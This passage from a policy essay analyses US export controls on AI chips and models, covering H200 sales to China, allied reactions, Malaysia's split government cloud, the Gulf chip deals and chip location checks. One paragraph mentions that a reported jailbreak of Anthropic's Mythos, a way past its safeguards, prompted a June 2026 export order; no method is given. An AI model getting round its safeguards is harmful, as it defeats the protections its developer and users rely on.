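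On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire writes that worry about Huawei as a rival partly drove the decision. Nvidia received a first licence for small quantities in February 2026. Each chip must pass through the United States for inspection and incurs a 25 per cent import tariff there, which gives the US government a share of the sale.

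Few chips followed. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). That revenue was $89 billion, so the H200s brought in less than $890 million. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything its licences covered, and took another charge of $0.4 billion. McGuire had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have arrived, little more than 1 per cent of that number.

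McGuire thought Beijing had refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic, to get permission to buy a better chip. The US offered the H200 five months after it licensed the H20, which fits that explanation. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 fit it less well, unless China is now holding out for Blackwell chips. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wants some Nvidia chips to relieve the shortage, but not so many that Huawei loses customers.

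On either explanation, Washington can't keep China dependent on American chips just by offering to sell them, because Beijing controls how many its companies may buy. But the experiment doesn't prove that selling would always have failed. By 2025 the United States had spent three years showing China that it might cut off supplies at any time, and nobody knows how Beijing would have treated Nvidia if Washington had never given it that warning.

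### Huang's case and Amodei's

In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang argued that shutting out American suppliers would leave Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," Huang said, referring to the mobile networks in which Huawei became the leading supplier. Differences between the two markets weaken the comparison. Huawei won 5G customers because it could deliver plenty of good equipment at low prices and no American company made complete networks. An American company leads in AI chips, and Huawei can't meet existing demand for its own.

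That shortage also weakens Huang's case for selling now. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, an H200 sold in China doesn't take a sale from Huawei and adds to China's compute. Huawei might have to charge less, and some developers would keep writing for CUDA, which would benefit Nvidia and perhaps the United States. Nvidia would take many more sales from Huawei once Chinese memory makers had caught up, but by then Beijing would have even less reason to let Nvidia in.

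Dario Amodei took the other side in a July 2026 policy statement: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." He argues that American chips would speed up China's AI development, and Anthropic also wants stronger action against smuggling. McGuire supports the argument about chips by noting that DeepSeek has repeatedly named a lack of compute as its biggest constraint. Under Amodei's policy, Chinese developers might still improve Huawei's software because they have no choice, but the policy also bars equipment sales, and that restriction is what holds Huawei back.

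Both men would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia would gain a very large market. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren telling Huang at the hearing on 3 December that the company had put profit before national security. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, whose models cost much less to use. It also rents many Nvidia chips through cloud companies, and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are easier for others to get. These interests are a reason to check the two men's claims, most of which outsiders can test against production and sales figures.

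### India's Cray and the PARAM machines

India's experience in the 1980s is the usual example of a refusal that backfired. India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP/24, one of the most powerful American supercomputers of the time. The US government feared that the machine could be used to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and approved only a weaker model, the X-MP/14, for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune to build a domestic supercomputer, and the centre completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

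India's engineers could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so they linked 64 slower ones and divided each calculation among them. India sold a few of the resulting PARAM machines abroad, including to Russia. More importantly, it trained a generation of engineers in parallel computing and created an institution that still builds supercomputers. If the refusal was meant to keep India from acquiring that skill, it failed. Huawei now follows the same strategy, connecting 384 Ascend chips in one system and planning to connect 8,192.

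India still relied on foreign chips, however. The processors in the PARAM 8000 came from Inmos, a British company, and later models used American ones. PARAM Siddhi-AI, which the centre built in 2020, runs on Nvidia's A100. Cray also still had buyers in India, where the weather agencies installed two new Cray supercomputers in 2018. The refusal led India to build its own computers from imported parts, and India resumed buying American machines once Washington would sell them.

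China is attempting something much harder than India did, because the United States also denies it the best processors, memory and machine tools, which India could buy from foreign suppliers. Huawei and its partners have to replace them all, which is why they are so far behind. If they succeed, Washington will have no supplier left to cut off. China also has a far larger home market to fund the attempt.

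### Telling cause from coincidence

Huawei's AI chip sales have grown since the controls began, but that alone doesn't show that the controls were the cause. Demand for AI chips has grown everywhere, and Beijing has promoted domestic technology even where foreign companies were eager to sell. It has spent heavily on a Chinese airliner, for instance, although Boeing and Airbus both wanted Chinese orders. A fair test would compare how fast domestic suppliers gained market share in products the United States restricted and in similar products it didn't. If they gained share at similar rates in both, industrial policy would be the better explanation.

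Dates would also help show whether the controls caused the switch. If they did, orders for Ascend chips and the number of programs written for CANN should have jumped after restrictions on Nvidia tightened in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, especially among companies that had depended on the restricted chips. A steady rise from 2018 onwards would point to Beijing's own plans. Nvidia's research spending has risen, but it might have risen more with Chinese sales, so the useful comparison is with chip designers that never sold much to China.

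The November 2026 rule offers a test in middle states. Buyers in the five countries it added, including Malaysia and Brazil, now need licences that buyers in the Philippines, for example, do not. If the five order many more Huawei chips over the next few years than comparable neighbours do, the licence requirement is probably a cause. Malaysia's interest in Ascend chips can't count as evidence, because it predates the rule. Researchers would also have to allow for Huawei's limited output, since a country that wanted to switch but could not get the chips would look like one that had chosen to stay with Nvidia.

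The strongest evidence would come from seeing which chips Chinese companies bought if Beijing let them buy as many H200s as Washington would license. If they still chose Huawei's Ascend chips at market prices, Huawei would be a real competitor, and refusing to sell Nvidia chips would achieve little. If they rushed back to Nvidia, as DeepSeek did when its training run failed, Huawei's current sales would be due more to the two governments' policies than to the quality of its chips.

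## What denial costs the United States with allies and middle states

Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, but a state that Washington refuses, or might refuse, can stop helping American investigators, split its orders between suppliers, or pay for a system of its own. These responses would hurt the United States most if they came from allies, because the chip controls depend on Dutch machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories.

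### Leverage and exit

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how this works. Global networks for money, goods and information tend to grow lopsided, so that a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub, and with suitable agencies and laws, can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut an adversary off from it (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its allies meet these conditions in international banking. On the internet, the United States could spy on traffic passing through American companies but had no legal means of making those companies cut other states off. The oil market has too many sellers for anyone to control a hub.

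The AI chip trade resembles banking more than oil, with Nvidia and TSMC as its hubs. The foreign direct product rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over chips that never enter the United States. The chip controls began as a chokepoint, and the customer checks and monthly reports in the November 2026 rule add something of a panopticon because they let American officials see who is buying and renting compute in Southeast Asia.

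When a state uses a chokepoint, it also warns everyone else who depends on that chokepoint. Farrell and Newman expect targeted states, and states that fear they will be next, to isolate themselves from the network, build a substitute, or look for hubs of their own to use in return. States stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The network would change fastest if allies left, because they control some of the hubs themselves or could credibly build new ones. Allies have not usually seen their dependence on the United States as a danger.

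But leaving can be very hard. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to punish foreign companies that traded there. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet". France, Germany and Britain then set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran beyond the reach of American sanctions. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. European companies had much more business to lose in America than to gain in Iran.

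### Allies in the second tier

The diffusion rule of January 2025 gave top-tier status to ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out 19 members of NATO. Poland, one of the 19, spent a larger share of its national income on defence in 2024 than any other NATO member.

The rule also restricted trade within the EU's single market. A German distributor, which can normally send servers to Warsaw as easily as to Munich, would have needed an American licence for a large order to Warsaw. On the day Washington announced the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič publicly objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

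The United States Studies Centre lists the treatment of strategic partners among the main criticisms of the rule. It gives Portugal and Austria as examples of NATO allies in the second tier, although Austria is not a member of NATO. When BIS dropped the rule four months after issuing it, it cited damage to relations with other countries as one reason.

The allies' complaints therefore seem to have worked, but Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had also warned that the rule would hurt their business abroad, and a new administration had little reason to defend its predecessor's work. The rule did not last long enough to show whether any ally would have bought fewer American chips because of it, but the allies did learn which of them Washington was prepared to put in the second tier.

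### Nineteen days without a model

The June 2026 order gave allies a better reason to worry. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser in *Lawfare*, BIS told Anthropic on 12 June to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Apart from the diffusion rule, which never took effect, it was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. BIS used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it, without publishing a rule.

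The order covered even foreigners working legally in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos, the more specialised model, which was otherwise open only to approved American institutions. Users abroad regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it, with tighter safeguards.

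The government's reasons for acting are still in dispute. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* reports that the letter is not public. Another company's report of a "jailbreak" of Mythos, a way past its safeguards, had alarmed officials. Anthropic calls the episode a narrow misunderstanding and says other models will do the same things. At least one security researcher who saw the work considers it defensive research. A later report, based on a single source, suggests that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to the model.

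For an allied government, the secrecy about the order's reasons may be worse than the order itself. A ministry that doesn't know why it lost access to a model can't change its behaviour to keep access to the next one, and can't judge how likely another shutdown is. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They accept that the order may be an exception, since Washington partly reversed it within weeks and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But they point out that governments tend to reuse an instrument once it has worked. Other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems, and an executive order issued the same month set up a standing process for reviewing models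 before release.

CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, argues that the order has already led customers in Europe and Asia to look for "less erratic" suppliers, and that China's open-weight models and cheap chips offer them an alternative. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says only that countries may turn to Chinese AI. Sales figures would be slow to show such a shift, because a company that still pays for Claude but has started testing a Chinese model as a back-up looks the same in Anthropic's accounts as one that has done nothing.

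### What carries over from models to chips

A refusal to sell chips can't produce the same shock. If Washington stopped licensing Nvidia's chips for Brazil, the country's existing data centres would keep working. Their owners would fall behind over several years and could use that time to find another supplier.

The uncertainty carries over to chip exports because the order rested on the same export-control law as the chip rules, and BIS had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20. A middle state planning a data centre that will take three years to build has to guess what American policy will be when the last chips are due.

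The order also gives a government that fears losing access to American models a reason to store the weights of an open model and buy its own chips to run it. For now, most of those chips would come from Nvidia, so the order may have shifted some business from American model developers to American chip designers. But if Washington also blocks the chip sales, it removes the most convenient way for these governments to stop depending on American models and makes Huawei's offer more attractive.

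This is a problem for Barnett's proposal to make remote access the normal way to use AI chips, because a state will accept remote access only if it trusts that the access will last. After June 2026, Malaysia has a good reason to prefer having chips in Johor to having a contract for remote use of chips in Oregon.

### GPS and Galileo

Allies that could lose access to a system may build their own, as Europe did with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone was enough to make others build alternatives. Between them, Europe, China and Russia spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, which are called Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances of access are even less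 credible for AI, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their own government.

Galileo ended Washington's power to leave Europe without satellite navigation, but the United States kept the alliance and its GPS users, so the precedent is less alarming than it may appear. Europe went on relying on GPS for more than 16 years after the United States stopped degrading the signal, because Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016. The United States had opposed the project, but in 2004 it agreed with the EU to make the two systems compatible, and an ordinary phone now uses both.

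A Galileo for AI would also be much harder to build. A navigation satellite stays useful until it wears out, while a frontier model is out of date within a year. Galileo had cost roughly €10 billion by the time it entered service. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single one-gigawatt AI data centre costs almost $40 billion, and its owner has to keep replacing the chips.

The EU's nearest equivalent is InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion and includes four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Even five would together hold fewer than the roughly 550,000 processors in Colossus 2, the American company SpaceXAI's data centre. Europe would gain computing power that no American official could switch off overnight, but it would import the processors and still need American chips to expand or renew that computing power.

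### Malaysia's two systems

Malaysia has tried to use both the United States and China. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei's chips for its $494 million government cloud, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The project would give the country more control over its data. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* adds that state-linked Telekom Malaysia manages it.

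The decision would have been a considerable victory for Huawei, since no foreign government is known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. It would also have defied a May 2025 warning from BIS, which initially said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls. After China protested, the Commerce Department cut those words and warned instead of the "risks" of such chips, according to the United States Studies Centre.

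In late October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, telephoned Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and asked him to include American companies in the project. According to 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Rubio argued that Malaysia had let Huawei into its 5G network after Ericsson had already won a contract, so it could make room for Americans in AI. He proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. The Malaysians were not pleased, but the offer came with $50 million. Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026) reports that Trump and Anwar announced the funding on 18 November, along with technical help and training.

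Malaysia had planned a single platform for all government data, including secrets. By December it was preparing to build two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). Officials now have to work out how the two will operate together and, more importantly, which data each will hold. Where they put the secret files will show whether Malaysia trusts the United States or China more. Running two systems will presumably also cost more than running one.

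Washington can count this as a partial success, since it turned a likely Chinese monopoly into a shared project for about a tenth of the original budget. But it also weakened its own controls. 凤凰网 reports that American chip limits will not affect the American-backed system, even though BIS had put Malaysia on its list of high-risk destinations two days before the $50 million announcement. Malaysia got money and easier access to chips after showing interest in Huawei.

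Egypt may get something similar. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei is competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government and that the Trump administration has been working on a rival bid. A government can use Huawei's bid to get better terms from the Americans even if it never buys an Ascend chip, and other middle states will probably notice.

Malaysia's interest in Huawei predates the November licence requirement, so American denial did not directly cause it. The government may have feared a future refusal, as Farrell and Newman would predict, or Huawei may have offered a good price. InternetUA cites a person familiar with the government's discussions as saying that it regards the choice as purely commercial. An older explanation is that Malaysia, which The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes as determined to stay neutral between the United States and China,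 might want one system from each whatever BIS did.

### How the five countries answered the November rule

The governments that BIS singled out in November 2026 as high-risk destinations replied politely. Singapore's ministries said that the country was "a trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that the ministries were also asking American officials how Singaporean companies could get "trusted access", in effect accepting the licence requirement while seeking a way around it.

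Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China, and promised to scrutinise data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports both responses.

Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left again and, if so, whether legally. After the announcement, Malaysia's most visible response was to accept American help with its national AI project. Brazil's response is unclear, because Ang covers only the four Southeast Asian countries and AsiaOne lists Brazil among the five without quoting its government. Brazil arguably had the most to complain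 about, since none of the public smuggling cases involves it.

Polite statements are weak evidence that the rule did no harm. BIS had threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, so open defiance would have put their trade at risk. A better measure will be how much these governments help with enforcement. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with the processors missing. American agents couldn't have entered that building on their own. If Indonesia came to see the controls as protection for American companies, it could answer the next request more slowly, and American officials couldn't prove the reason.

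### Complaint is cheaper than exit

Defenders of the controls can fairly say that most states have complained but kept buying American products. On 25 June 2026, with the order against Anthropic still in force, the State Department announced new members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. They included Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina, and brought the total to more than 20 countries, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Because the Netherlands controls ASML's exports, its decision to join matters more than a speech about dependence. But governments prepare such decisions over months and may not have wanted to abandon one over a dispute less than two weeks old.

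Middle states are also buying American AI infrastructure. A week after BIS announced the November rule, Stan (2026) reported in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that a White House export programme would supply American AI clouds to the Philippines and Malaysia and a $1 billion data centre to Brunei.

The main reason is that almost no government can afford full independence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and, on that trend, will pass $1 billion by 2027. Britain has strong researchers and a government willing to spend, but its leading laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google's parent company. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users lost access to Anthropic's models in June along with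 everyone else.

A more limited exit is affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open or licensed models for its own ministries and critical services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and fine-tune a national model for a few million. They advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep a tested open model in reserve. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, the US president likewise told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

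They also warn that the reserve is less secure than it looks. Reports in July suggested that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. A careful government would therefore keep its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run them.

A ministry can keep paying for American models, with no visible break with the United States, while arranging its affairs so that losing them would be a nuisance rather than an emergency. If many governments do that, American companies will keep most of their sales, but each later threat of refusal will achieve less. Customers' present loyalty is also weak evidence of how they would act if they had a better alternative. Farrell and Newman's test compares the drawbacks of staying with the benefits, and the benefits are very high for as long as Huawei is short of chips. A government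 with a grievance that is too hard to act on in 2026 could easily act on it in 2030.

### Haves and have-nots

Some of the resentment is about fairness and would remain even if every refused state could find another supplier. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows nuclear weapons to the five states that had tested them before 1967 and forbids them to all other members. India never signed, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Chip controls invite the same complaint, because the United States decides who may have frontier compute and already has more of it than any other state.

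Chip controls are harder to defend than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in two respects. Under the treaty, the five nuclear states promised in return to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The diffusion rule's exemption for small orders resembled the first promise, but the United States has offered nothing like the second and is building frontier AI as fast as it can. Giving up nuclear weapons also does not make a country's hospitals and banks run worse, but going without compute might.

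The treaty has nonetheless lasted, and almost every state belongs to it. Most members feared a neighbour with a bomb more than they resented the inequality. Middle states might accept limits on frontier compute for a similar reason, since someone could use a stolen model to attack a port in Malaysia as easily as one in California. But the treaty's members agreed to its terms and can read them, whereas the United States drew up the diffusion rule's tiers alone and did not publish its criteria for the top tier.

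Belfield proposes an international agency that would judge states by their AI rules rather than their alliances. Such an agency would answer the charge of favouritism better than any American list. It would also have a duty to promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful nuclear power. It would do less about inequality, because the states that already have the chips would have the most influence over the rules.

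The November 2026 rule exempts American companies from the new licence requirement, so the owner's nationality determines who needs a licence. BIS can defend this on security grounds, because it can punish Microsoft far more easily than a company in Kuala Lumpur. But the exemption also protects American companies from local competition, and Malaysian customs officers, whose records American investigators need to trace the chips, cannot tell which purpose it serves.

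## Selling compute on conditions

Washington can also sell chips on terms that limit who uses them, where they are kept or what they are used for. Each type of limit removes some of the risks of an unrestricted sale but leaves others, and each depends on someone acting in good faith.

| Option | What it prevents | What it misses | Depends on the good faith of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with security terms | Open resale, careless storage of model weights | Breaches that nobody inspects | The buyer, and officials who enforce the terms |
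| Data centre run by an American company abroad | Secret resale, unscreened customers | Seizure, power cuts or attack in the host country | The company and the host government |
| Remote access to chips held elsewhere | Loss of the hardware, use after a cut-off | Weights the customer has already copied, customers behind front companies | The operator, and the government that can order a cut-off |
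| Government-backed export package | Reliance on a Chinese supplier | Misuse by the customer, unless the contract covers it | The suppliers and the government that backs them |
| Chips that report their location | Quiet removal to another country | Remote users, and misuse on the spot | Whoever guards the chips' secret keys |
| Chips that limit their own use | Forbidden jobs, such as very large training runs | Older chips without the mechanism, skilled tampering | Whoever designs, makes and updates the mechanism |

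### Licences, operators and packages

A licence can require guards, customer checks and regular reports, but someone has to verify that these conditions are met. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) laid off staff and lost $20 million of its budget in 2025, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. CSIS had estimated three years earlier that the bureau needed $25 million more.

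An American company that runs the data centre itself has more to lose from a breach, because the US government can punish it at home. The diffusion rule's company authorisations and the November 2026 exemption for American buyers both relied on this. But the company can't stop the host government from closing the site.

With remote access, the operator can end the contract and learn something about the customer's work from its own records. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other jobs with 95 per cent accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. The tests were in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried the method on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a large job between several cloud companies, none of which sees the whole job.

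In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to invite groups of American companies to offer other countries complete AI systems, including chips, cloud services, models and security, with help from federal loans and guarantees. The offers to Malaysia and Brunei follow the same approach. These export packages can win customers that might have gone to Huawei, but the subsidy doesn't make a customer more trustworthy, and the sale still has to satisfy the export rules. The program also has the Commerce Department promoting exports that its own bureau has to police.

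Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggests using Emirati and Saudi money to help build data centres for American cloud companies in poorer countries, as Microsoft and G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, have planned in Kenya. China currently spends more public money than the United States on AI infrastructure abroad.

### The Gulf agreements of 2025

The Gulf is the main test of selling compute on conditions. After the United States tightened its licence rules in 2023, several Gulf projects stalled, and Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*.

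On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the diffusion rule, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that the Emirates promised strict measures against diversion and that the two governments would strengthen checks on customers. Only the largest American cloud companies and approved cloud providers would get the computing power.

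Under a preliminary agreement that Lawfare describes, the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. If those were GB300s, G42's share would equal about 380,000 H100s a year. The diffusion rule would have let one approved company reach 320,000 in total by 2027.

Humain, Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. On 19 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Each allotment is equivalent to about 132,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the diffusion rule would have let a whole middle state import over three years under ordinary licences.

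The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025) reports that BIS was still "engaging" with G42 and Humain about the requirements when it announced the approvals. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the exports, asked the department to publish the terms, as did the American Security Project, which is more worried about the exports. The diffusion rule had set out its physical-security terms in full, including a ban on windows in server rooms. Outsiders can't tell whether G42 must meet similar terms.

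The terms on China are just as hard to define, and G42's record shows how a company can meet them without changing much. In 2024, G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which helped it win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Lawfare reports that the stakes went to a new investment vehicle controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, who also controls G42.

Lawfare proposed that Washington demand more from both Gulf states while it still could, such as limiting their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and replacing Chinese cloud services in government. At the time, an Emirati government platform called TAMM ran on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform.

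Neither concession appears in the public terms. The condition that Washington visibly enforced was financial. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department released the November licences only after pressing the Emirates to make investments they had promised.

### What had arrived by December 2026

Far fewer chips have reached the Gulf than the announcements suggested. Before July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, according to Just Security. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025.

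Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported on 8 December 2026 that a G42 subsidiary had finished the first two buildings of the UAE-US AI campus and was starting to commission them. Together they have 200 megawatts of capacity, 4 per cent of the planned 5 gigawatts. Just Security estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre holds 35,000 GB300s, so the two buildings could hold about 70,000 and the finished campus 1.75 million. The number of chips inside is not public.

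Humain is still expanding. In October 2026 it announced a further programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The remaining capacity would hold about 11,000 chips. The whole programme amounts to less than 5 per cent of the 600,000 chips Humain had said it planned to buy.

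Slow licensing and the war with Iran each explain part of the delay. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates early in the fighting. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in March and were still down in the summer. Licence conditions such as guards and intrusion alarms protect a site from thieves and spies, but not from missiles.

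The war also weakens the commercial case for building there. Just Security models a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital cost. Under these fairly mild assumptions, an Emirati data centre earns less than an American one.

### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 BIS replaced most of the Emirati licences with a list of approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moves the country into the export group that contains America's close allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes that the Emirates are the only member of that group outside the multilateral export-control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

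Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access for the Emirati government and G42. The text of the rule is narrower than that. Chips still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on the list, which covers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI;
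- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the companies must become American by then or apply again. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more oversight of it. BIS will also "favorably review" licences for MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

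The change removed a check on the buyer and also one within the US government. When G42 needed licences, officials who distrusted the company could object to each one. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system doesn't allow that debate. The commerce secretary decides on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no role in the decision.

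Just Security warned in the summer that the change had also removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were terms of the old licences. The November 2026 rule seems to have closed much of this gap. It includes a licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from embargoed states. Morrison Foerster classes this requirement as an end-use control, and under the July rule, a place on the approved list doesn't override such controls. So G42 would apparently need a licence to rent a large cluster to Alibaba, but not to use the cluster for its own work.

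### The case for the deals

Supporters argue that selling the chips strengthens the American side. The Middle East Institute describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" in which the United States has to add capacity abroad to stay ahead. But as long as chips are scarce, a GB300 in Abu Dhabi is one that a company in Texas can't have, so the deals mostly move computing power instead of adding to it. The argument would be strong if the main shortage were electricity or building sites. Whether the computing power sent abroad still counts as American depends on who controls the data center.

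A better argument is that selling chips gives the United States influence. The Gulf states want chips that only the United States can supply in large numbers, so Washington can ask for something in return. The Emirates have also backed the United States against Iran, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says they have reaffirmed a promise to match their AI spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, says the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security and calls some of the criticism "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

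Refusing to sell would have drawbacks too. Chinese companies moved in when American licences stalled, though they could offer platforms more easily than large numbers of chips. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University calls the policy a gamble that sales and innovation will outweigh the greater risk of technology reaching adversaries, and says it isn't clear which approach is right.

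### The case against, and leverage after delivery

Critics worry about the buyers as well as China. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf monarchies could use the technology for surveillance, repression or war. Since July the Emirati armed forces have been able to import AI chips without a licence, so BIS has little occasion to ask how the chips will be used.

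Other critics doubt that Washington bargained on security grounds at all. Just Security reports that the November licences came after the Emirati national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Senator Elizabeth Warren brought up the purchase again when BIS published the July rule. The timing doesn't prove that the licences were granted in return for the investment, but the administration can't easily answer the suspicion because the licence terms are secret.

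Just Security mainly objects that the United States gave away leverage and got little for it. Once the chips are installed, an exporter can refuse only further orders, repairs and software updates. If an American company has moved its own work to Abu Dhabi, the US government also has a reason to avoid a dispute with the UAE.

Washington regains leverage as the buyer's chips age and its share of the world's computing power shrinks. G42 will want more chips in 2028 as badly as it did in 2025. Washington can preserve that leverage by selling in small batches and checking each one before it releases the next, which is roughly how the 35,000-chip licences worked. The July rule dropped the batches but kept an expiry date of April 2027. It won't be clear until then whether the date has any effect, because BIS can simply renew the approvals.

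Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and the rest of the Gulf to seek the Emirates' new status. The United States will find it awkward to refuse them terms it gave to a country with weaker ties.

### Chips that report their location

Some of the mistrust would matter less if the chips could report on themselves. The simplest check uses a signal's travel time. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay.

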